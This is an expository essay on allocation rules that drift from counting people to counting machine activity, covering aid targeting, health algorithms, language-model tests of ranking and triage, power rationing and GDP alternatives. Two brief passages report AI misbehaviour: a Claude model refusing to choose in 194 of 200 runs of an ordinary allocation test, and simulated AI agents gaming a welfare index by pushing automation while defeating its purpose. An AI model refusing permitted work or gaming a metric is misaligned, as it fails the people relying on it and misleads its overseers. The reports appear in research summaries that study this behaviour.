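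In *Who's Actually Paying?*, Hodge (2026), who works at the blockchain analysis company TRM Labs, tried to estimate how many payments did involve AI. Hodge counted only payments through known x402 facilitators on three blockchains, which came to $52.7 million between May 2025 and September 2026. That is about a fiftieth of what Bitquery's broader definition gives for August alone. After Hodge removed addresses that paid themselves, bulk payments from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten different buyers, $25.6 million remained.

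Two further tests looked for agents among the remaining payers. The looser test counted any payer as an agent if its payments averaged less than a dollar and varied in amount. The stricter test also required that this pattern last for months and that the payer either appear in a public registry of agents or buy from more than one seller. By these tests, agents accounted for between 0.6% and 7.5% of the remaining money, or roughly $150,000 to $1.9 million.

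The number of sellers would be an equally poor guide for an investor. Bitquery found nearly 75,000 sellers on the blockchain Base whose payments went through one group of connected wallets. Yet only about 1,300 sellers on Base received ten or more payments in July, and the median seller earned $2.50 in August. Most of the sellers were probably abandoned experiments.

Purchases for a particular person may hardly appear in these data. Visa distinguishes tiny payments between programs, often for data or computing, from payments by agents that book a flight or manage a subscription for someone. It expects ordinary payment cards to suit the agents that act for someone. But PYMNTS's *Visa CEO Says AI Shopping Has Arrived but Agentic Payments Haven’t* (2026) reports that, according to Visa's chief executive, Ryan McInerney, people have been slow to hand over their cards. They use AI to choose what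 to buy and then usually pay for it themselves, so the payment still corresponds to a person even though software did most of the shopping.

### People who act through software

Hodge's tests check whether a payment came from an AI agent, not whether it served anyone. They would exclude a simple script that reorders someone's medical supplies every month, because the price never changes, even though a person depends on the delivery. A program that buys random data to test a server could pass the looser test without serving anyone. Hodge acknowledges part of this problem, noting that an agent that repeatedly pays for only one service would look like a script.

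The same problem arises when a website discards all automated traffic. For example, 1,000 residents might use a city's website to arrange care visits and home repairs. Most use a browser themselves, but some rely on an AI agent, which makes more requests because it checks many pages. A company also copies the site to resell its data.

| | Residents | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Residents using a browser themselves | 900 | 9,000 |
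| Residents using an agent | 100 | 5,000 |
| Company copying the site | 0 | 6,000 |

If the city assumes ten requests per person, it would estimate 2,000 users from the total of 20,000, twice the real number. Deleting all automated requests lowers the estimate to 900. That is only 10% too low, but it leaves out all 100 people who delegate.

The residents who delegate to agents are unlikely to be a random sample. People who are blind, cannot use a keyboard or find long forms confusing have more reason than most to let an agent fill in forms for them. Suppose 60 of the 100 delegating residents have such a disability, along with 20 of the other 900. Disabled people are 8% of the site's users but only about 2% of those left in the filtered data. If the city funded support for disabled residents according to measured use, it might cut that support even though many of them were using the site.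 If it also blocked automated visitors, those 60 people could lose access to the service.

This would not happen to everyone who uses assistive technology. A screen reader reads out pages in an ordinary browser, so a website would normally count its user as a human visitor. The risk is greater for people whose agents open pages and submit forms on their own. The traffic figures above do not record whether anyone behind a request is disabled, so they cannot show how many disabled people a strict filter would miss.

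Counting each agent as one person would create the opposite error, as Moltbook's 88 agents per owner show. The city would need to know which resident each agent was acting for and count that resident once. Some blockchains have public registries where people can claim an agent as theirs, but Hodge notes that most participants do not use them and that the claims are unverified.

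## Algorithms that already allocate care and aid

American health systems underestimated the needs of some sick patients because they offered extra care using software that treated cost as a measure of need. This is the best-measured case of a failed proxy in an allocation algorithm. It involved no AI agents, but a city that ignores automated requests could make a comparable mistake and conclude that few disabled residents use its services.

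### Equal cost and unequal illness

Many hospitals and insurers in the United States run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so software helps to choose the patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used tool through the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The tool used one year's insurance claims to predict what each patient would cost the next year. The hospital automatically identified the top 3% by predicted cost for the programme and asked doctors to consider everyone above the 55th percentile.

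The tool predicted costs well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But at the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of conditions, so they were sicker than white patients with the same costs. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers such as transport and childcare, distrust of the health system, and the way doctors treat Black patients. In the first section's model, these patients produced less activity per unit of need. Leaving race out of the tool's inputs could not help, because the difference was in the costs the tool was trained to predict.

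Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a correction by replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients among those automatically selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They also trained new models on the same kind of data with different targets. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, but 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The change is smaller than in the simulation, probably because the simulation used the illnesses patients turned out to have, which a model has to predict.

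One can argue for predicting cost, since the programmes exist partly to save money and insurers record costs carefully. The cost model was also better at finding expensive patients. The 3% of patients it ranked highest accounted for 16.5% of all costs, compared with 12.1% for the top 3% under the model of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues reply that these programmes mainly prevent medical crises and do not lower costs overall. However, their alternative is still a proxy, because somebody who never sees a doctor has no recorded diagnoses.

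### What changed after the study

*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* notes that the findings came from a single algorithm at one medical centre, but Obermeyer and colleagues reported that the manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million insured patients nationwide. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. A new target that combined health with cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

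Press reports identified the tool as Impact Pro, from UnitedHealth's subsidiary Optum. New York's regulators soon asked UnitedHealth to stop using it unless the company could show that the tool did not discriminate. In 2022 California's attorney general asked hospitals which decision-making algorithms they used. A federal rule issued in 2024 requires health organisations that receive federal funds to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use inputs such as race, sex or age, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. Checking the cost tool's inputs for race would not have revealed its fault, though, because the fault was in what the tool was built to predict.

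Researchers have since developed more general tests from the case. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* has reviewers ask whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. It also warns about inputs, citing a stroke model in which colon cancer screening was a significant predictor. Screening doesn't affect stroke risk, but it identifies people who use a lot of health care.

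Adding risk factors can make such a model worse. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* revisits the cost tool to study which factors to include. When the target is biased, designers should leave out a factor that, after accounting for the others, goes up with the proxy but down with the real outcome. Living close to a specialist clinic might be one, if it makes people healthier but also leads them to use more care. Stoyanovich and Wood, in *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, pair the Obermeyer study with an article by Kusner and Loftus, who want designers to model the causes behind their data. In such a model, access to care would affect costs separately from illness.

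These tools remain common. One insurer quoted in *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias* says it uses algorithms in "almost every aspect of our business".

Automation did not cause the failure, but it could produce the same one by changing how much ill people spend on care. Suppose two equally ill patients each need ten consultations a year, at $150 each. The first sees a doctor every time and costs $1,500. The second has an AI service handle six of them for $5 each and costs $630, or 58% less. A tool that predicts cost would rank the second patient lower. As with machines that cluster in some places, the danger is greatest when some groups switch earlier than others. Automated monitoring that bills for every reading would instead raise a patient's costs and ranking.

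The case also shows that checking whether a tool predicts its proxy accurately is not enough. Obermeyer and colleagues could find the error only because they had diagnoses and laboratory results to compare with the costs. An electricity operator with only meter readings could not do the equivalent check.

### Phone records and poverty in Togo

The government of Togo had no list of its poorest residents when the pandemic began in 2020. It launched Novissi, a programme that sent cash to people's mobile phones, and first chose recipients by place and by the occupation recorded in the voter register. It later worked with the charity GiveDirectly to expand the programme to rural areas and used machine learning to choose recipients.

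Emily Aiken, Joshua Blumenstock and colleagues described the method in the 2022 paper *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*. Satellite images and other data first helped identify the 100 poorest cantons (small administrative districts). The researchers then surveyed a sample of phone subscribers about their living standards and trained a model to predict consumption from patterns in phone records, such as calls, texts and mobile-money use. The programme paid registered people in those cantons whose predicted consumption was below $1.25 a day.

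Phone data reduced exclusion errors, meaning poor people whom the programme missed, by 4% to 21% compared with the geographic options the government had considered. If a geographic rule missed 60 of every 100 poor people, for example, the phone method would have missed between 47 and 58. But the errors were 9% to 35% higher than they would have been with methods that need a full household register, which Togo did not have.

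People without a SIM card, whom the Haitian phone data also missed, could not receive money however poor they were. Applicants also needed a voter card, had to hear about the programme and had to register through a phone menu. A better poverty model would not have helped anyone who failed at these steps.

Later work shows that a model of this kind may miss changes in people's lives. In a randomised trial of Novissi, surveys showed that the payments improved food security and mental health. Aiken and colleagues could not detect similar benefits when they estimated living standards from phone data, although related methods had distinguished richer from poorer people reasonably well. The recipients were all quite poor, and the improvements were small compared with the differences the model had learned from. An agency that used such a model to decide when people no longer needed help could therefore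 end their aid at the wrong time.

Poverty models also become outdated. In *Moving targets* (2023), Aiken, Ohlenburg and Blumenstock studied simpler models that predict poverty from household characteristics in six countries. Accuracy fell by roughly 1.5 to 1.9 percentage points a year, partly because the relationship between those characteristics and poverty changed and partly because the recorded data went out of date. Phone use can change faster than household characteristics such as roof material. If people move their calls to internet apps, the network records fewer calls even though nobody has become poorer, and an AI assistant that sends messages for its owner could make the owner look richer. People may also change their phone use deliberately, as Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight found in a field experiment in Kenya that rewarded particular patterns of use.

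### Language models that rank households

A caseworker can paste two case files into a language model and ask who should come first, without anyone having to choose a target or train anything. The model's answer still depends on some idea of need, which the caseworker may never see.

Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025), in *Street-Level AI*, tested language models on decisions about homeless services in St. Louis, where the city's stated priority is to help the most vulnerable households first. In one experiment, eight models, including GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, chose which of two households should get longer-term housing instead of a shelter bed. When the models saw only each household's predicted risk of becoming homeless again, seven of the eight tended to favour the household with the lower risk. This goes against the city's priority, although it is defensible to help people who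 are likely to do well, and some members of the public chose the same way in an earlier study.

In the second experiment, two small models ranked 325 single adults, 698 families and 561 young people based on their answers to official questionnaires. Each model compared about 40% of possible pairs, and an algorithm turned the results into a ranking. Pokharel and colleagues ran the whole procedure twice and calculated the rank correlation between the two runs, which is 1 for identical rankings and about zero for unrelated ones.

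| Agreement between two runs | Single adults | Families | Young people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.03 |

The models' rankings had correlations of between −0.20 and 0.22 with the city's own vulnerability scores. This alone does not prove the models wrong, because researchers have criticised those scores for bias and oversimplification, and the scores barely predicted which families or young people received intensive help. The disagreement between runs is harder to justify, because the households had not changed. Leaving questions blank also affected a family's rank, though not in a consistent direction.

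The follow-up, *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026), obtained far more stable rankings from the same records and from 500 emergency patients. Agreement between runs, this time measured by Kendall's τ, was about 0.85 or higher. Llama 3 8B, which the first study had also used, scored between 0.88 and 0.92. The new instructions defined vulnerability and asked for a short justification, and a low "temperature" setting made the answers less random. The results suggest that much of the earlier instability came from how the researchers had used the model, although the study did not isolate the effect of each change.

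It also measured whether a model contradicts itself within a single run. If household A comes before B, B before C and C before A, no ranking can satisfy all three judgements. With T such circular triples, the coefficient of consistency is

ζ = 1 − T / Tₘₐₓ,

where Tₘₐₓ is the largest number possible. A judge who tossed a coin would make about a quarter of all triples circular and score close to zero. On the family records, Llama had a ζ of 0.87 and Qwen2.5 7B had 0.79, which means that roughly 3% and 5% of triples were circular. But Qwen's rankings were more stable between runs, with a τ of 0.93 against Llama's 0.88. Two runs thus put about 3.5% of pairs in a different order with Qwen and 6% with Llama. An agency that checked only one kind of consistency could therefore choose a different model from an agency that checked only the other.

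A model can also be highly consistent while relying on a bad proxy. For example, one that always ranked the household with the neatest paperwork first could score perfectly on both measures. All the ranking models had only seven or eight billion parameters, because the records could not leave the researchers' own computers. They are much weaker than today's leading systems, although agencies with the same privacy rules may also have to use small models.

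### Finding need and weighing errors

The models in *Can LLMs Help Allocate Public Health Resources?* (Afane, Wang and Chen, 2025) had to find the evidence themselves, whereas the homelessness models were given a description of each household. Afane and colleagues asked each model to distribute 1,000 childhood lead tests among the neighbourhoods of Chicago, New York or Washington, using criteria such as the number of untested children and past rates of lead exposure. They checked how many of each city's three highest-priority neighbourhoods appeared in the model's top three.

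| Model and mode | Correct, out of 9 | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5, deep research | 6 | 19.6 minutes |
| ChatGPT 5, agent mode | 5 | 23.0 minutes |
| Claude 4.5, extended thinking | 5 | 2.6 minutes |
| Claude 4.5, deep research | 3 | 11.8 minutes |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, deep research | 2 | 3.1 minutes |

The average was about 0.46. None of the five models put West Englewood, one of Chicago's worst-affected neighbourhoods, in its top three. Two also left out the Washington postal area with almost twice the lead prevalence of the next highest. According to Afane and colleagues, the models used old figures when newer ones were available and relied on articles that described neighbourhoods as vulnerable without giving data.

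Afane and colleagues judged the models against a ranking of neighbourhoods that gave lead prevalence a weight of 0.5 and divided the rest between untested children and public health insurance. Another reasonable weighting might change some of the "correct" answers. They report only one allocation for each model and city, so it is unclear how consistent the answers are. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may search better.

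Even a model that judges need well needs a threshold for how much certainty to require before acting. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) separated judging need from setting that threshold in emergency triage. They re-examined an earlier test of ChatGPT Health, a consumer service, on 576 cases written by doctors, 64 of which were emergencies. The service had recommended an emergency department for only 48% of the emergencies, missing about 33, and had wrongly recommended one for about 10% of the other cases.

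Yamin and colleagues asked 18 combinations of models and reasoning settings for the probability that each patient needed emergency care, and separately for a recommendation. From the two answers they inferred a cost ratio R, the harm of missing an emergency relative to the harm of an unnecessary referral. A decision-maker who minimises expected harm should refer a patient when the probability exceeds

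1 / (1 + R).

If R is 1, the threshold is 50%, so a patient with a 20% chance of an emergency stays at home. If R is 5, the threshold is about 17%, so the same patient goes to hospital.

The models distinguished emergencies from other cases well, but the weight they implicitly gave a missed emergency relative to an unnecessary referral varied with the model and the amount of reasoning. When Yamin and colleagues told GPT-5-mini, the model reportedly behind ChatGPT Health, that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral, it caught roughly 50% more emergencies without making more unnecessary referrals. GPT-5.4 followed the stated ratios closely, Claude models moved in the right direction but less than instructed, and some small models hardly moved when they did not reason first.

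An unstated priority does not fully explain the results, because ChatGPT Health caught fewer emergencies than was possible using GPT-5-mini's probabilities at the same rate of false alarms. Yamin and colleagues could not find out why, since the exact service was no longer available. The cases were also fictional, and patients did not compete for beds.

### Fairness judgements and job titles

People disagree about what is fair, so it matters whether models reflect their views. In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave models the same questions that 150 people had answered about dividing ten items among four individuals. Each participant received a bundle and said whether it was acceptable or whether they would swap it for someone else's. Seven models matched between 55% and 67% of individual human answers. The small Phi-4 matched the most, while the much newer GPT-5.6 Terra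 matched 61%.

Models were usually stricter than people in judging allocations. Most readily accepted an allocation if they rated no other bundle above their own, but rejected weaker compromises that people accepted about half the time. Models took more than 80% of the swaps that benefited both sides, whereas people took fewer than half. Most models never made a swap that helped somebody else at their own expense. When asked whether a share was acceptable, models compared it with a fair share or with other people's bundles, but when offered a swap, they reasoned mostly about their own gain.

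A model that always applies strict fairness might block a compromise that everyone involved would accept. But Han and colleagues deliberately left out need, merit and past disadvantage, so the results don't show how a model would treat a sick person who asked for a larger share. The human answers also came mainly from the United States and Canada.

Lee (2026) did include need in *The Authority Expectancy Effect in Multi-Party Conflict*. Six models had to give the only sleeping bag in a disaster to either Alex, who had a stiff hand, or Riley, whose ear was ringing. Lee kept the injuries the same, changed the jobs and ran each version 200 times. Grok 4.5 chose Alex 38 times without job titles, but all 200 times when Alex was a head nurse and Riley a student nurse. Llama 3.3 chose Alex 198 times without job titles, but only 33 times when Alex was a surgeon and Riley a nurse. Gemini and GPT chose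 Alex every time in all three versions.

Job titles therefore changed who received help in some models, but not always in favour of the more senior person. This is not necessarily bias, because a nurse who stays warm may be able to treat other people. Lee also counted refusals as results, which mattered because Claude refused to choose in 194 of 200 runs when Alex had a medical report and neither person had a job title.

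### The missing experiment

None of these tests compares people with an automated facility. Lee's comes closest because it holds injuries constant while changing a sign of economic or social standing, but both candidates are people. These tests therefore don't show whether a language model would supply power to a productive but empty building before homes.

Researchers could test this directly by asking a model whether to send one megawatt for six hours to a block of flats or to an automated facility. They would vary only the description of the facility, keeping the residents, medical equipment and outdoor temperature the same. Every version would state that nobody depends on the facility during those hours.

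| Feature of the facility | Low version | High version |
|---|---|---|
| Economic output per hour | $2,000 | $2 million |
| Staff, all working safely elsewhere | 2 | 200 |
| Transactions per hour | 1,000 | 10 million |

Combining the features in every way gives eight versions. The staff have to work elsewhere because people inside the building would have needs of their own. The description should also say that the owner can make up lost production the next day without cutting anyone's pay, since lost output might otherwise imply harm to workers. If the model's choices still changed with output, staffing or transactions, it would be treating them as reasons in themselves.

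Most models might choose the flats every time when 200 people live there, so the researchers should repeat the test with fewer residents. They could then estimate a rate of exchange, much as Yamin and colleagues recovered a cost ratio. Let P be the probability that the facility gets the power, O its hourly output in dollars and N the number of residents who would lose power. With staffing and transactions fixed, the model's choices might roughly follow

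ln(P / (1 − P)) = a + b log₁₀O − cN.

A tenfold increase in output would then offset the needs of b/c residents, for example 30 if b were 0.6 and c were 0.02. In a model that allocated only by need, b would be zero.

Each version would need many runs, with the order of the two sites reversed in half of them and refusals counted separately. With 200 runs, the margin of error for a choice made half the time is about seven percentage points. A control version should say that a hospital relies on the facility, because a model that still ignored the facility would be using a building's occupancy as a proxy for its importance. The researchers should also compare instructions that state a goal, such as preventing harm to people, with instructions that state none. They should put the same choices to grid operators and members of the public.

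A second test should leave out the number of residents and give only output, staffing and power use, which is closer to the information an operator has during a shortage. The researchers would record how often the model output a question about who depended on each site before it chose.

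## Ways to tie allocation back to people

Counting people is the most direct way to repair an allocation rule that has begun to track machines instead of people. A census tries to list everyone in a country, so a new server hall doesn't change the count. Where people's needs differ too much for a count to be enough, planners can include a measure of suffering in the rule or guarantee everyone a minimum. They can also keep the old proxy and check regularly that it still works.

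### Counts, registers and person-hours

Censuses miss some groups more than others. The Census Bureau estimated that the 2020 American census had undercounted Hispanic residents by about 5% and Black residents by 3.3%, while overcounting non-Hispanic white residents by 1.6%. It finds such errors by interviewing a separate sample of households and checking how many of the people in them also appear in the census. Leaving aside duplicates, if the census lists n₁ people in an area, the survey finds n₂, and m appear in both, the estimated population is

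N = n₁n₂ / m.

With 900 people in the census, 500 in the survey and 450 in both, N is 1,000, so the census missed 100. The formula assumes that people the census missed are no harder for the survey to find than others. But a family that avoids one interviewer will probably avoid the other, which makes the estimate too low. These errors are small compared with those that automation can cause, as when the planner who counted cars on road 2 inferred twice as many people as were there.

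The American census takes place only every ten years, and the most recent one cost about $14 billion. Some countries instead keep population registers, which officials can consult at any time, but people who move abroad often forget to deregister. Germany's 2022 census found 82.7 million residents, about 1.4 million fewer than in the official figures.

A precise list of who lives where can also be dangerous. During the Second World War, the Census Bureau helped American officials locate Japanese Americans for internment. The bureau now adds random errors to its published figures for small areas, so a block with five residents may appear to have eight. These errors largely cancel out over a city, so the figures are accurate enough to divide money between cities, but not to decide which of two buildings to search.

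During an outage, planners can count the people without a service and the hours they go without it. *Smart Power Limits* (Reguant and Wagner, 2026) cites a comparison by Wolf and Wenzel of four ways to choose which German counties lose power. Choosing counties to affect the fewest people tended to reduce the damage, as did minimising the total social cost.

Even researchers who study harm to people often measure it by counting workers. *Review on modeling the societal impact of infrastructure disruptions due to disasters* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) covers 113 papers. In one, the research team used the number of health employees without power to represent lost health care. In another, the team measured harm to businesses partly by counting absent employees. The first measure would show little harm from a blackout at an automated laboratory with few employees, even if many patients were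 waiting for results.

### Suffering that grows with time

Minimising person-hours, as the repair crew did in the earlier example, treats the first hour without a service and the fiftieth as equally bad. For water or food this is clearly wrong. *On the Appropriate Objective Function for Post-Disaster Humanitarian Logistics Models* (Holguín-Veras, Pérez and colleagues, 2013) proposed that relief planners minimise the cost of transport plus a *deprivation cost*, the economic value of the suffering people experience when they lack something they need.

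Van Steenbergen, van Heeswijk and Mes (2023), in *The Stochastic Dynamic Post-Disaster Inventory Allocation Problem with Trucks and UAVs*, use the function

γ(δ) = e^(0.065δ) − 1,

where γ is the accumulated cost for one person after δ hours without supplies. It is about 3.8 after one day, 21.6 after two and 107 after three.

Suppose two sites need water. Site A has 300 people who last had water 12 hours ago, and site B has 100 people who last had it 48 hours ago. A truck can unload at either site now and at the other 12 hours later.

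| | A first | B first |
|---|---|---|
| Total time without water, in person-hours | 9,600 | 12,000 |
| Deprivation cost at A | 350 | 1,130 |
| Deprivation cost at B | 4,840 | 2,160 |
| Total deprivation cost | 5,190 | 3,290 |

A planner who minimises person-hours sends the truck to A because more people are waiting there. Under the deprivation-cost function, B comes first, and the total cost is 37% lower. When the second site always waits the same extra time, the rule reduces to giving priority to the site with the highest

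n × e^(0.065δ),

where n is the number of people. Waiting another 10.7 hours raises a site's priority as much as doubling its population would. Site A would need more than about 1,040 people to go first. An automated depot with nobody in it has a priority of zero, no matter how much water its cooling system uses.

Pérez-Rodríguez and Holguín-Veras (2016), in *Inventory-Allocation Distribution Models for Postdisaster Humanitarian Logistics*, explain why simpler rules fail. If planners set a fixed penalty for each missed delivery too low, the software skips distant villages and incurs the penalty. A rule that minimises unmet demand does not account for how long people have waited. It may also add up their missed meals, although somebody who has not eaten for three days cannot eat three days' food at once.

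The method has weaknesses. Pérez-Rodríguez and Holguín-Veras use the same function for everyone, because relief workers rarely have detailed information about individuals. That keeps rich people from counting for more, but it treats a baby and a healthy adult as equally able to go without water. Their model resets the cost to zero once supplies arrive, so it ignores lasting injury. It also forbids deliveries to any place that has gone without a critical item for longer than people could survive, because it assumes everyone there has died. If villagers were alive because they had found an unrecorded well, the model would still forbid deliveries to them.

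Deprivation costs are hard to estimate. In *Econometric estimation of deprivation cost functions*, Holguín-Veras, Amaya-Leal and colleagues used contingent valuation, a survey method that asks people to put a money value on hypothetical situations. They confirmed that the cost of lacking drinking water does not rise in a straight line with time. But answers in money can depend on income, as they do for the value of lost load, so planners should not estimate a separate function for each neighbourhood.

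Someone also has to keep the inputs current. In van Steenbergen and colleagues' model, aid workers in each district report how many people lack supplies and estimate what they will need next. In simulations using this information, adding cargo drones to the trucks reduced the longest waits by 19% to 40%. If the estimates came from phone activity instead, the fleet could deliver just as efficiently to the wrong places.

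### A guaranteed minimum of electricity

Planners can also set a minimum, or floor, that the optimiser may not trade away. The large-load rules in Texas protect homes by making data centres give up power first, but they don't guarantee power to any particular home. A floor would give each home its demand or a fixed amount f, whichever is smaller, and the operator would optimise only the rest. With 100,000 homes and an f of 0.5 kilowatts, this takes at most 50 megawatts. If the district has 80 megawatts, at least 30 remain for everything else. If it has only 40, the operator must lower the floor or leave some homes without power. Holguín-Veras and colleagues raised the same objection to fixed minimums in disaster relief, where supplies may be too scarce to meet them.

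Reguant and Wagner studied a version for homes, in work so far published only as a draft and a working paper. A utility would use smart meters to cap how much power each selected home can draw, instead of cutting off whole neighbourhoods in turn. People could keep a refrigerator, some lights and a phone charger running, and the street lamps would stay on.

Capping homes' electricity use often inconveniences fewer people than a blackout does, because a small number of homes use a large share of the electricity. For example, if 90 out of 100 homes use 0.5 kWh in an hour and the other ten use 5.5 kWh, the average home uses 1 kWh. To save 20 kWh with a random blackout, a utility would have to cut off about 20 homes. It could instead cap 50 randomly chosen homes at 1.5 kWh. About five of these would be heavy users, who would each give up 4 kWh, and the other 45 would notice nothing.

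More generally, a cap affects fewer homes than a blackout that saves the same amount if

average use of homes above the cap − cap > average use of all homes.

In the example, 5.5 − 1.5 is 4, which is greater than 1.

Reguant and Wagner tested the idea on hourly data from nearly 1.3 million Spanish households. With a cap of 0.25 kWh per hour, the utility would have to select two homes for each one it would otherwise have blacked out. With a cap of 1.5 kWh, it would have to select nine, but the cap would restrict fewer than one of them on average. Applying the 1.5 kWh cap to every home would save only about 13% of household demand, so a deeper shortage would need a lower cap.

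Which households lose out depends on how the utility caps their electricity. A uniform cap mostly affected richer households, which use more electricity. A cap proportional to the maximum power in each household's contract affected poorer households more, because richer ones tend to pay for capacity they rarely use. A uniform cap can also hurt poorer households in places where many of them heat with electricity, such as the Madrid region.

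It is less certain that everyone would prefer caps. Reguant and Wagner show that all households would under one common model of risk, but in that model having no electricity at all is infinitely bad, which is a strong assumption for an hour's outage. Under milder assumptions, some heavy users would prefer a small chance of a blackout to a larger chance of a cap.

The meter also enforces the limit crudely, by cutting the power when a household exceeds it for long enough. Somebody must then unplug something and reconnect. People who are out may come home to spoiled food, and someone who is bedridden may not be able to reach the switch. A home oxygen concentrator draws around 0.3 kilowatts, so it would exceed the tightest cap by itself. Because the limit applies to each meter, a family of six gets no more than a person living alone. But an empty holiday home, which a utility might count as a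 customer during repairs, uses little of its allowance and leaves the rest for others.

France tried such limits on 115,000 customers in 2024. In Spain, 99% of households had suitable meters by 2018, so the remaining cost there would mostly be for warning people, exempting medical equipment and helping those who cannot reconnect themselves.

### Proving that an account belongs to a person

Anyone can create a thousand online accounts, so accounts are harder to tie to people than electricity meters, which stay in one place. In the 2024 paper *Personhood credentials*, Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig and other researchers proposed a way to limit accounts per person without making people reveal their names. An issuer, such as a government, checks that an applicant is a real person who does not already have one of its credentials, then gives them a secret digital key.

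When the holder opens an account, their device produces a mathematical proof that it has a valid key, without revealing which one. It also derives a pseudonym from the key and the name of the website. The same key always gives the same pseudonym on the same site, so the site can easily spot a second account, but two sites cannot match their pseudonyms to track someone.

This would help with delegated activity. If each agent on the city's website carried its owner's pseudonym, the city could count the 100 residents who delegate without blocking anyone. On Moltbook, a million agents registered by one enthusiast would count as one owner.

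The best-known credential of this kind is World ID, issued by World, a project that OpenAI's Sam Altman co-founded. A spherical camera photographs the applicant's irises and converts the image into a code, which the system compares with the codes of earlier applicants. World had verified more than 10 million people by early 2025. Even five times that number would be less than 1% of the world's population, so no public service could yet treat the lack of a World ID as a sign that an account is fake.

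Government schemes reach far more people but can still exclude those who need help. India has issued biometric Aadhaar numbers to well over a billion residents. In a randomised trial covering 15 million beneficiaries, Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar studied the effects of requiring biometric checks for subsidised food in the state of Jharkhand. The checks alone did not reduce theft and waste. People who had not previously registered an ID received 10% less food aid by value.

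The mathematics behind a credential doesn't stop its holder from selling or lending it. In 2023, sellers reportedly offered World IDs to buyers in China for as little as $30. At that price, faking 1,000 residents costs $30,000 instead of almost nothing, which would deter someone who wants to distort a web poll but not someone who could collect $100 of aid for each fake resident. Issuers can make credentials expire or ask holders to verify themselves again, but each extra check risks excluding people who are ill or live far from an office.

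Payment also makes it harder to know whether people consent freely. World has given tokens to people who sign up. In January 2025, Brazil's data protection authority banned it from paying for iris scans, reasoning that money could sway people in need.

A credential is therefore best used to avoid counting one person many times. It does not show that the holder is present or needs anything. A public service that uses one should accept several kinds of proof and keep a staffed desk to help people who have no proof.

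### Measures beyond GDP

The people behind national statistics are real, but GDP may not reflect how they live. In May 2025 the UN secretary-general appointed the High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP to propose alternatives. Its report, *Counting What Counts* (2026), recommends 31 indicators to accompany GDP, close to half of them taken from the UN's existing development goals. They cover four areas: peace and other foundational principles, current well-being, equity, and whether a country can sustain its well-being. The group calls it "myopic" to judge AI by its contribution to GDP alone, because faster productivity growth and mass unemployment could occur together.

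Governments have not adopted the list. According to the United Nations (2026), talks led by Spain and Malaysia resumed in November and should lead to negotiations on a General Assembly resolution. Countries still disagree about whether to have one headline number, several or none. Mexico has matched 21 of the 31 indicators to its own data, and Britain tracks 59 well-being indicators of its own.

The expert group also wants these measures to influence development finance and how international bodies classify countries. They would then become part of an allocation rule, so it matters whether they would still reflect how people are doing after automation. A simple test is whether a measure would improve if machines produced far more while most people gained nothing.

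Kandasamy (2026), in *GAGI*, proposes an index meant to warn governments about exactly this. It starts from GDP per head and adjusts for inequality:

GAGI = (1 − G) × GDP per head / consumer prices, relative to its value in 2010.

G is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same income and approaches 1 if one person has all the income. In the following example, prices stay constant, all of GDP goes to residents, and incomes are equal within each group.

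| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GDP per head | $60,000 | $120,000 |
| Income of each person in the richest tenth | $240,000 | $876,000 |
| Income of everyone else | $40,000 | $36,000 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.30 | 0.63 |
| GAGI | 1.00 | 1.06 |

Nine people in ten have lost a tenth of their income, yet the index has risen by 6%. It is far less misleading than GDP, which doubled, but readers would not learn of those losses from it. Median income would have fallen by 10%. If all further growth were shared equally among the richest tenth, each extra dollar of GDP per head would still add ten cents to the inequality-adjusted total.

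The index is less accurate when the owners live abroad, because their profits count toward GDP but not toward the residents' incomes used to calculate the Gini coefficient. It would therefore have jumped in the year Ireland's GDP grew 26%. Using modified national income instead of GDP would remove much of this error.

GAGI also adjusts for inflation twice. Kandasamy uses GDP figures that already exclude inflation and then divides them by consumer prices. Kandasamy defends this because the two price indexes cover different goods, and expects the difference between them to matter less than inequality. But the formula divides by the whole rise in consumer prices, not by the difference. American consumer prices rose about 44% between 2010 and 2024, which alone lowers GAGI by about 30%. The increase in the American Gini coefficient that Kandasamy reports, from 0.400 to 0.418, lowers it by only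 3%. The second inflation adjustment therefore probably accounts for much of the gap that the paper finds between GAGI and GDP.

An index that passes the test today may still fail once somebody optimises it. Kandasamy (2026), in *The Human Utility Factor*, multiplies scores for agency, well-being and economic stability into one number and simulates an economy in which AI agents learn by trial and error to raise it. The agents settled on heavy automation and little redistribution, which satisfied the formula but defeated its purpose. Kandasamy concludes that a minimum level of redistribution must be enforced separately. Ruan and colleagues similarly want safeguards that stop gains in one part of life from cancelling serious losses in another, though nobody has tested their framework in practice.

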